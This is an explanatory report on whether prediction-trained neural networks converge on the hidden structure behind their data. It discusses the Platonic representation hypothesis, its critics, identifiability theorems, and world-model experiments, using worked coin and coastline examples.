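# Whether more data and larger models lead AI systems to the true hidden structure of the world

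## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine-learning researchers disagree about what a model learns when it is trained only to predict data. Developers show a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) billions of words, images or sensor readings, and gradually change its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the next word or the missing patch of a picture. They don't supply the grammar, physics or human motives that produced the data. The network may still learn some version of these, because they make the data predictable. Or it may learn another way of predicting, which more data and a larger network may only refine.

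Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, stated a strong form of the hopeful view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. Text has its statistical patterns because people have thoughts and feelings and act on them, so Sutskever reasoned that a network that captures those patterns well enough must also capture something about the people.

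The history of astronomy gives a reason to doubt the claim. Kepler could predict orbits almost perfectly from geometric patterns, such as the ellipse with the sun at one focus, but he could not explain why planets follow them, and the patterns did not help with other problems. Newton's laws imply Kepler's orbits and also help solve many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to ask whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only patterns like Kepler's or has also learned laws like Newton's.

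### Data, and what lies behind them

The data-generating process is everything that produced a data set, including the parts that were not recorded. For the handwritten digits that many machine learning students start with, people wrote the digits with pens, and a scanner turned each one into a grid of 784 brightness values. The latent structure of this process consists of the hidden variables, such as which digit the writer had in mind, and the rules that link them to each other and to the pixels. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes the world, the observation function that turns the world into measurements, and the data, which are all that the network receives.

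Predictive fit is how well a model's probabilities match data drawn from the same source as its training data. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the source produces outcome $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the model gives it $q(x)$, then

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is large when the model gives tiny probabilities to things that happen often. In their main phase of training, language models minimise the average of $-\log q(x)$, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the source. Here $p$ is the distribution of the *observations*, and the formula contains no hidden variables, so if two different latent structures produce the same $p$, this training objective cannot favour either.

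### Two coins that pass for one

Suppose one person tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Another has a bag of two bent coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and repeatedly draws a coin at random, tosses it once and puts it back. The chance of heads on each toss from the bag is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5, and the tosses are independent, so someone who sees only the heads and tails cannot tell the bag from the fair coin, however many tosses they see. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of heads has a KL divergence of exactly zero in both cases, even though it does not represent the hidden variable in the second case, which is the coin drawn.

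The result changes if whoever draws a coin keeps it for two tosses. Two heads then come up with probability ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.34, against 0.25 for a fair coin, and the "always 50%" model is off by about 0.096 bits per pair of tosses. A thousand pairs will contain around 340 double heads, compared with around 250 for a fair coin, a gap far too large to be luck. A modest number of these pairs therefore reveals the hidden choice of coin, which no number of tosses could reveal when a new coin was drawn each time.

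(It reveals that there *is* a hidden choice. It does not yet reveal the coins. A bag from which one draws a 72.5% coin 64% of the time and a 10% coin the rest of the time produces exactly the same pairs, down to the 34% of double heads. Keep each coin for a third toss and the two bags separate: three heads in a row have probability 26% with the original coins and about 24.4% with the impostors.)

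Statisticians call a hidden structure identifiable if no other structure could have produced the observed distribution, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the coins' names. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves the general rule behind the example. A mixture of $m$ unknown sources is identifiable if each draw of a source comes with $2m-1$ observations, which for two coins means three tosses per draw. For every $m$, there are mixtures for which $2m-2$ observations per draw are too few.

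Their theorem compares the true mixture only with rivals that have no more sources than it has. Without that restriction, three tosses are not enough either. A bag from which 18% of draws give a two-headed coin, 18% a two-tailed coin and 64% a fair one gives every pattern of three tosses the same probability as the bag with the 20% and 80% coins. A fourth toss is needed to tell the two bags apart. The data therefore determined the answer only with the help of an assumption about how complicated the world is.

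Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning method to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Vafa and colleagues note that every learning method needs one, because if any function could have generated the data, no way of extrapolating is better on average than any other. Much of the dispute over large models is about whether their inductive bias, which nobody designed with the laws of nature in mind, favours the true structure.

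### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

People say that a model "understands" its domain or "has a world model" on the basis of quite different results. These phrases can refer to at least four achievements, and a model can attain one without the others.

One is predicting well, meaning low KL divergence on more data from the same source. The "always 50%" model does this perfectly for the bag where a new coin is drawn for every toss.

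Another is agreeing with other models. Inside a network, each input becomes a long list of numbers, its representation. The numbers mean little from one network to the next, so researchers compare relations, such as whether two photographs that are close together in one network are also close together in another. Representational similarity is the extent to which two models place the same inputs in the same relations. One common measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is the average share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, from 0 to 1. High agreement doesn't by itself show that the models match the world, which takes a further argument. For example, two observers of the coins who both say "50%" agree completely, though neither knows there is a bag.

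A model may also encode the true hidden variables. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) formalises this as approximately inverting the data-generating process, that is, recovering the latent variables from the observed data. Experimenters usually look for them with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of the larger model's representation. In a well-known 2017 case, a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews contained a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

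Li and colleagues set two conditions that keep such findings from being trivial. The probe must be simple, since a complicated one could compute the structure itself, and the same kind of probe must fail on the raw input. Raw counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some social and geographical facts, so finding that map in a network given those counts is little evidence that the network built it. They also don't infer a world model from accuracy alone, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Similarly, when each coin stays for two tosses, a table that gives heads a 68% chance after heads and a 32% chance after tails predicts the second toss as well as anyone can without seeing the coin, even though the table has no entry for the coins.

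The most demanding of the four is answering correctly when the world is changed. Suppose someone takes the 80% coin out of the bag. Heads now come up 20% of the time, whereas a fair coin would have stayed at 50%. An observer could not have known from the earlier single tosses which to expect. This is a case of distribution shift, a change between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is tested on, caused here by a deliberate intervention. In the taxonomy of *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a purely statistical model can predict only while conditions stay the same. A causal graph, which records what influences what, also covers interventions. Questions about what would have happened otherwise require knowing the mechanism by which each cause has its effect as well. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains that more observation alone does not reveal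 the causal structure, because the same observational distribution is compatible with a whole class of causal structures. Choosing among them requires assumptions or experiments.

Authors use "world model" in different senses. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions for later work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires an internal state that goes beyond the present observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. The broader sense is more useful here, so in this report a world model is a model's internal account of the states of an environment and how they change.

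Experiments show a difference between representing the environment's state and correctly predicting how it changes. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, it must give distinct states of the environment distinct internal codes. Second, for every state and every action, encoding the environment's next state must give the same code as encoding the current state and then applying the model's own dynamics for one step.

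In one study, researchers trained three current designs (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple simulated tasks, including swinging a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. They then had each system predict its own future internal states under a fixed list of actions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when those predictions were badly wrong only a few steps ahead. Probes recovered positions well in most conditions, with errors 0–7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled targets. They recovered velocities less well, with errors of 3–22% on the same measure. When the systems worked from pixels on the cart-and-pole task, their predictions drifted from the true path within 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

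A further demonstration isolates the point. The researchers gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to the rules by which it imagined the state changing. Probes still read out the state perfectly, and the rewards fell all the same. So a successful probe is evidence about what a model encodes, and much weaker evidence about whether the model can work out what an action would do. (All of this concerns small test worlds. It proves that the achievements can come apart, and leaves open whether scale would bring them together.)

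### Who holds what, and why it matters

Predictive fit is enough for many uses. A shop that forecasts next week's sales doesn't need to know the true causes of demand, so long as next week resembles last week. But predictive fit is not enough when the purpose is to explain. Vafa and colleagues point to models of proteins, gene regulation and molecules that scientists hope to use to discover deeper principles. Their own orbit model predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, yet after further training to output forces, it implied a law of gravity that made no sense. The same concern applies to the proposed "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world instead of acting in it. Its builders mainly need data and computing power if learning to predict well also means learning the latent structure; otherwise, they have to get that structure from somewhere else.

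In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola make the best-known case for convergence. They argue that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument strictly covers only observations that lose no information, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a theorem on when models trained separately on different media must learn the same representation.

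Critics doubt different parts of the claim. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether image models and text models really agree, finding that they share broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. The measurements are still in dispute. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models do continue to move closer to vision models when the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement across the two media stays well below agreement within one.

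Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, are skeptical about the internal structure of individual networks. They compare two that draw the same picture of a skull, one trained conventionally and one evolved through an open-ended search, and find that the networks' internal workings differ radically. In the conventional network, information that belongs together is split into disconnected pieces. The researchers expect this disorder to do the most harm where training data are sparse, including at the edges of human knowledge, where an AI scientist would have to work. Vafa and colleagues test whether a model relies on the true state of the world when it learns a new task from a few examples, and find that it mostly does not.

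Some of these positions are compatible. Huh and colleagues define the reality that models converge on as the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. This claim is about statistics, so it could be true of models that still need a further assumption about causes to predict the effect of an intervention, such as someone reaching into the bag.

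## The argument that data, tasks and model size force convergence

The Platonic representation hypothesis makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that capable networks come to represent things in similar ways. The second is that the representation they come to share is a model of the process behind their data. Huh and colleagues argue for the first by describing three pressures that should grow as developers scale up data, tasks and models. They support the second with a short derivation about an idealised learner.

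The argument has a precedent in convergent realism, a view in the philosophy of science that Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended. It holds that theories get closer to the truth as science progresses. The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* splits this view into three claims: a definite world exists independently of minds, scientific theories describe it approximately, and progress brings them closer to a true account. Huh and colleagues cite this tradition and apply its idea to neural networks instead of scientific theories.

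The argument's second source is an experiment in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021). The paper contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has its own internal representations, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which successful networks all end up with roughly the same ones. The second name comes from Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. To test which scenario is closer to the truth, the researchers joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, froze both, and trained only a simple layer in between. When the networks differed only in their random starting values, joining them added at most about 3 percentage points of error on small photographs. Joining a network trained with human labels to one trained without them added up to 5 points. Early layers that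 had been trained on more data improved the weaker network they were joined to.

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is the Anna Karenina scenario plus the claim that the shared representation reflects reality. (Stitching is a fairly forgiving test of sameness, since the connecting layer may stretch and skew one representation to fit the other.)

### More tasks, fewer solutions

The first pressure toward convergence is that fewer representations can work for a thousand tasks than for ten, because every training example and every objective rules some out. Predicting the next word across the whole web involves many tasks at once, so a network that does it well should have few options left. Cao and Yamins had earlier named this the contravariance principle, under which harder goals have fewer solutions.

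The argument assumes that a constraint on what a network outputs also constrains how the network computes it. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear response a network must use to solve the task. If linear maps (plus a shift) relate two networks at that layer and the next, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the first network's $d$ units in that layer have an exact counterpart in the second, up to rescaling. A companion theorem assumes agreement only at the last layer and works backwards through the network.

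These results concern minimal networks, which have no more units than the task requires. If a task requires all 100 units of a layer, every unit has a match. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still requires only 100, the guarantee covers a tenth of them. This is in tension with the second pressure, which relies on networks getting bigger. Developers usually scale data and size together, so $m$ may grow as fast as $d$, but nothing in the theorem suggests that it will.

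### Bigger models and the single optimum

The argument from model size assumes that a globally optimal representation exists, as Huh and colleagues state explicitly. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may learn different, worse representations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the optimal one, and if training finds it, their representations will match.

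A task may have a single best *function* without having a single best representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this in a network simple enough to solve on paper. The network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get its output. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden representation but leaves the output $W_2W_1x$ the same. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solve the task perfectly and whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

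Low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't rule out the elephant. Robustness to noise in the *weights* does, as does keeping the weights as small as possible, in which case the training data alone determine how similar any two items are in the representation. Some aspect of training other than accuracy must therefore determine which representation a network learns.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify one possible cause of convergence. They study deep networks built from the same kind of matrix multiplication and find that almost all the perfect solutions have different internal representations. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, behaves roughly as if it also penalised large gradients. Among the perfect solutions, that penalty selects the same representation for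 every network, up to rotation and scale, even when each network receives a differently transformed version of the inputs. None of the three pressures causes this convergence, because there is only one task and all the solutions compute the same function, so none of them is simpler or needs a larger network.

It is also fragile. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break it, among them training without the randomness of batches, giving the two networks inputs with unshared features, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Huh and colleagues, however, name weight decay as a source of convergence, and Braun and colleagues find that small weights do determine the similarities. These results are compatible because the similarities that small weights produce depend on how the inputs are encoded. Two networks that receive different encodings, such as photographs and sentences,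 can therefore end up with different similarities.

### Simple for a network, simple in nature

The third pressure is that deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size. It is supposed to keep a billion-parameter network from fitting its data in some needlessly complicated way of its own.

There is good evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They gave each network the answers for 64 strings, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 strings. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.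 Their performance on simple targets fell when Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. On very complex targets, the networks did poorly with either setting, and the more strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the true one.

So the bias helps to the extent that the world is simple in the same sense. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the bias often matches the world, since most real data sets have short descriptions and even language models with random weights tend to generate sequences that have them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the match depends on the domain. Earlier work had traced the bias largely to the ReLU, a function that standard networks apply at every unit, which leaves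 positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each data set, Teney and colleagues used a training procedure to design a replacement for the ReLU. The replacements barely improved on the ReLU for classifying images. On 16 data sets of tables, where standard networks generally do worse than decision trees, they closed the gap by fitting more complex functions.

What counts as simple for a network thus depends partly on an engineer's choice of that one function. If most developers make the same choice, their networks may well converge, but that agreement would be partly about the ReLU. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to truth through the belief of many physicists that the fundamental laws are simple. That may be right, and yet simple laws don't make every quantity worth predicting a simple function of pixels or words. (The same bias can also lead a network to shortcuts.)

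### Why different media could yield the same geometry

The three pressures, if they work, explain why networks converge but not what they converge on. Huh and colleagues answer that second question for a contrastive learner, a system that learns by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur together from pairs matched at random.

In their model, the world is a sequence of events $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_T$ drawn from a finite list. A camera, a microphone or a writer turns each event into an observation. The crucial assumption is that this mapping is one-to-one, meaning that each event always gives the same observation and different events give different observations. Let $P_{co}(a,b)$ be the probability that two events drawn from within a short time window are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their individual probabilities.

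The learner receives some pairs drawn from the same window ("positive") and some whose members come independently from anywhere in the sequence ("negative"). It assigns a vector $f(x)$ to each observation $x$ and uses the inner product of two vectors, a single number that is large when they point the same way, as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. If a fraction $p$ of all the pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate:

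$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{p\,P_{co}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P_{co}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\text{PMI}(a,b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two events. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The second term is the same for every pair.

On a stretch of coast, breaking waves might make up 10% of events and gull cries 5%. If the two were unrelated, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of nearby pairs would be a wave and a cry. If the true figure is 2%, the PMI is log(0.02/0.005) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. When there are as many positive pairs as negative ones, the constant is zero, so the ideal learner gives waves and gull cries an inner product of 1.39, which corresponds to 80% confidence that such a pair is positive. Two events that occur together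 a quarter as often as they would if unrelated get an inner product of −1.39.

Now let a second learner work from written notes about the same coast. Because the translation is one-to-one, the note for a gull's cry turns up exactly when the recording of one does, and every probability in the formula carries over:

$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=\text{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y.$$

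Here $X$ is sound, $Y$ is text, and $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are the constants. Neither learner was trained on the other's data, yet their inner products differ only by a constant. If $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are equal, one set of vectors is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other.

Vectors with exactly these inner products may not exist, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that they do exist if the world is smooth enough, but their condition is narrow. It requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which excludes the waves and the gulls, and that each event recur near itself often enough to make up for the unevenness in the rest of the table. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the vectors can also exist in some worlds that don't meet it. An exact fit may still need as many dimensions as there are events.

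### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues used colour to test whether something like this happens with real data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart from a standard collection of small photographs. They counted how often each pair of colours occurred together and computed the pair's PMI. Then they placed the colours in a three-dimensional space so that pairs with a high PMI were close together.

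For language, Huh and colleagues put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word. They fed the sentences to two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words, and turned the distances between the resulting vectors into three-dimensional layouts in the same way. They rotated, shifted, scaled and flipped each layout for the best fit, then compared all of them with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look equally different to people. The layouts are roughly the same. Huh and colleagues partly reproduce an earlier study by Abdou and colleagues, which had also found that larger language models come closer to human colour perception.

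The study supports the claim that co-occurrence in pictures and co-occurrence in text carry similar information about the same things, a part of the argument that could easily have failed. It is weaker evidence about image networks, because it represents the pictures with a table of counts rather than a network. Colour is also a favourable case, since a common colour word refers to a fairly definite region of colour space, and few other words are tied so closely to what a camera records.

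### Observations that lose information

Huh and colleagues concede that the derivation does not strictly cover photographs and captions, because these are not one-to-one records of events. They ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

The coast example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the coast also has owls. Their hoots are as common as gull cries, at 5% of events, but hoots and waves make up only 0.1% of nearby pairs. The sound learner assigns 1.39 to waves and gulls, and log(0.001/0.005) ≈ −1.61 to waves and owls. If the note-taker writes "a bird calls" for both birds, bird calls make up 10% of events in the text and occur with waves in 2.1% of pairs, so the text learner assigns waves and bird calls log(0.021/0.01) ≈ 0.74. Both learners are optimal, so more data would make their estimates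 more precise but would not make them agree.

The derivation also assumes that both learners observe the same events at the same rates. If people photograph the coast on sunny days and write about it after storms, the PMI tables for photos and text will differ even if both record events perfectly.

Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker claim as a starting point for real data. Representations will still converge when the inputs are rich enough and the models large enough. Otherwise, similarity will rise only to a ceiling set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model. In a first test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths, and found that language models' representations were more similar to those of vision models when the captions were longer. This fits the idea of a ceiling, but nobody has derived the ceiling as Huh and colleagues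 derived the original result.

Most of the experiments use language models, which differ from the idealised learner in that they predict the next word. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* shows that this objective fixes the inner product of each context with each possible next word, up to a constant for each context, but does not fix the inner products between contexts. If all the context vectors are stretched along some direction and the word vectors are shrunk to compensate, every prediction stays the same. The distances between contexts change, though, and so can their nearest neighbours, which researchers compare. If language models do share a geometry, the way they are trained must be part of the explanation, as in Ziyin and Chuang's result, because the objective alone does not determine that geometry.

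The same paper replaces the 2024 derivation with a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. These learn to give related inputs similar vectors, while a second term in the objective stops the vectors from all collapsing to a single point. If two media record the same states and keep them all distinct, and the training pairs link the same states equally often, then the two networks are solving the same optimization problem. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the networks' vectors must match up to rotation. When the training pairs differ between the media, the theory limits how much the vectors can differ.

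*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Xin Li, 2026) challenges the condition that there is only one solution. The theorem's motivating example is a pair of observations of one scene. If both observations come from the same state, the pairs never link one state to another, so the network gets no information about which states belong near each other. In a world of 60 states and vectors of eight numbers, the optimal solutions then form a family with 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for only 28, and two perfectly trained networks can differ as much as the objective permits. The formal theorem also allows pairs of different but related states, and it holds for these if the solution is unique. But Li points out that the experiments don't establish uniqueness, and that captions violate the no-confusion condition anyway.

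### What pairs of events leave out

If all the assumptions hold, every learner arrives at the same table of PMI values. Huh and colleagues take reality to be the full joint distribution over events, but this table contains only pairwise statistics of that distribution.

Those statistics don't record the order of events. $P_{co}$ counts two events as a pair whichever comes first, so a world in which glasses fall and shatter has the same table as the time-reversed world, in which shards gather into glasses. Pair statistics also don't determine the statistics of triples. The bag of 20% and 80% coins and the bag of impostors that matches it on every pair of tosses both give heads and heads a PMI of log(0.34/0.25) ≈ 0.31, but they differ on runs of three. Nor do the statistics identify causes. A falling barometer and a storm have a high PMI, but that doesn't help predict the weather after someone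 pushes the needle down by hand.

According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), most work on the hypothesis has compared models of still images and text, and little of it has examined how models represent the effect of an action on the state of the world. A network trained on video or on actions may learn much more than a PMI table, but the derivation gives no reason to expect two such networks to represent the additional information in the same way.

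*Reality and Practice* objects to the name "Platonic" on related grounds, because the mathematics arrives at a co-occurrence statistic of the data-generating distribution, and the philosophical framing does not follow from that. Huh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, without further physical meaning, and they present pointwise mutual information (PMI) as only one candidate for what networks converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge towards.

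Huh and colleagues also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose from their claim of convergence. A system that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and they expect such cases to matter more if energy and computing power run short. The exemption covers a good deal of scientific AI, such as models trained only on proteins or only on planetary orbits.

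## Theorems on when hidden variables can be recovered

Huh and colleagues' derivation ends with a table of how often pairs of events occur together, but more than one hidden structure can produce the same table. Several theorems state what else a learner would need for only one structure to fit its data. Some show that two models must match each other, and others that a model must match the world. These results are easy to confuse because their proofs are similar and both are called identifiability.

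### What counts as the same answer

Take a family of models with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $p_\theta$ be the distribution that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the data. The classical definition, from which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, start, calls the family identifiable if

$$p_\theta=p_{\theta'}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta=\theta'.$$

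Neural networks almost never meet this definition. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. Theorists therefore replace $\theta=\theta'$ with $\theta\sim\theta'$, which means the two models are the same up to a stated class of changes, and a smaller class makes the theorem stronger.

The most common version is "up to a linear transformation". Suppose a network encodes each sentence as two numbers, which give the position of a dot on a sheet of rubber graph paper. A linear transformation can turn the sheet about its centre, flip it over, or stretch it evenly along any direction. The grid squares all become identical parallelograms. Dots in a straight line stay in a straight line, and a dot halfway between two others stays halfway. If a straight line separated the English sentences from the French ones, some straight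 line still does. Bending or crumpling the sheet is a nonlinear transformation and can destroy all of these properties.

A linear transformation can change distances, so two networks can match up to a linear transformation and still have a poor mutual nearest-neighbour score. Theorems that guarantee a match up to rotation are stronger, because rotations preserve distances.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the optimum produces the same one, up to the stated changes. It is structurally identifiable if it also corresponds to a hidden component of the data-generating process.

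### Turning the hidden variables by 45 degrees

Suppose a camera photographs a disc whose size and brightness vary independently from one picture to the next. Let $z_1$ be the size and $z_2$ the brightness, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). Now turn the sheet by 45 degrees, which gives two new variables:

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

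$u$ and $v$ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on the distance from the origin, and $u^2+v^2=z_1^2+z_2^2$, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables.

This allows two different worlds. In one, a hidden dial $z_1$ controls the disc's size and an independent dial controls its brightness. In the other, dials $u$ and $v$ each affect both properties, since the size is $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and the brightness is $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. The two worlds produce the same pictures equally often, so an observer can't tell which world this is, however many pictures they see. Yet turning up $u$ by one unit raises both size and brightness by 0.71, whereas turning up $z_1$ changes only the size.

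Any other angle gives another pair of dials, so infinitely many pairs fit. These pairs differ only by a linear transformation. A worse case is a nonlinear transformation that turns each dot about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. Each ring of dots rotates onto itself, so the cloud keeps the same distribution, but straight lines become spirals.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose there are at least two independent hidden variables $z$ with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. Researchers call variables mixed in this way entangled.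 A learner that sees only the observations cannot tell whether they were generated from $z$ or from $f(z)$, and a representation that perfectly separates the coordinates of one entangles those of the other.

The argument also works for variables that are not normal. Two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which an observer could easily distinguish from the original. To keep the square, one can convert each variable to the value at the same percentile of a bell curve, rotate, and then convert back. The point (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1) on the bell curves, then (1.41, 0) after the rotation, and finally (0.92, 0.5). The new points fill the square evenly, as the old ones did, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

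Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task can be done in practice, since real processes may have structure that an inductive bias can exploit if it matches the process. To test whether existing methods had such a bias, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to separate hidden factors. The random starting values and the strength of the methods' penalties mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without using the true factors.

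The theorem covers single observations with no accompanying information. Recovery was also impossible in the bag-of-coins example until each coin was tossed twice. The positive results below likewise use additional information, such as labels, paired observations or the next word.

### When two models must match each other

Language models and most classifiers share the same final step. The network turns the input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, and it also has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next word or label $y$. The probability of $y$ is

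$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two models of this form give identical probabilities for every input, their vectors $f(x)$ are equal up to a linear transformation. The proof is short. Take two words $a$ and $b$ and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

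Both models make the same predictions, so the left side is the same for both. Each pair of words therefore gives one linear equation connecting the two models' vectors, and $M$ pairs give $M$ equations. If none of the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ is a linear combination of the others in either model, we can solve the equations. One model's vector then always equals the same matrix times the other model's vector.

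This requires at least $M+1$ words or labels. Language models easily meet this requirement. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, and the vectors in its smallest version have 768 numbers. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories with a vector of 512 numbers does not meet it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement and also allows the two models' vectors to differ in length. Its theorem does not constrain any directions of $f(x)$ that have no effect on predictions, but in the directions that do, the two models must still match up to a linear transformation.

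Marconato and colleagues use this to explain a familiar pattern in language models, that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear pattern like this, every other model that makes the same predictions has it too. The pattern is then a property of the predicted distribution rather than of a particular network.

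Up to a linear transformation, $f(x)$ is a list of the model's log odds between words, and the equations in the proof do not describe what produced the text. The representations of two models therefore match just as well when both make the same wrong predictions as when both are right. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other but not to the true hidden variables.

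The theorem predicted the behavior of trained networks fairly well. Roeder and colleagues measured mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear transformation turns one representation into the other and 0 if the two have no linear relation. They trained pairs of small networks to identify which lower patch of a photograph belonged with a given upper patch. The correlation rose with more training, more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Agreement across sizes was much higher in the last layer, which the theorem covers, than in three earlier layers, which it doesn't cover.

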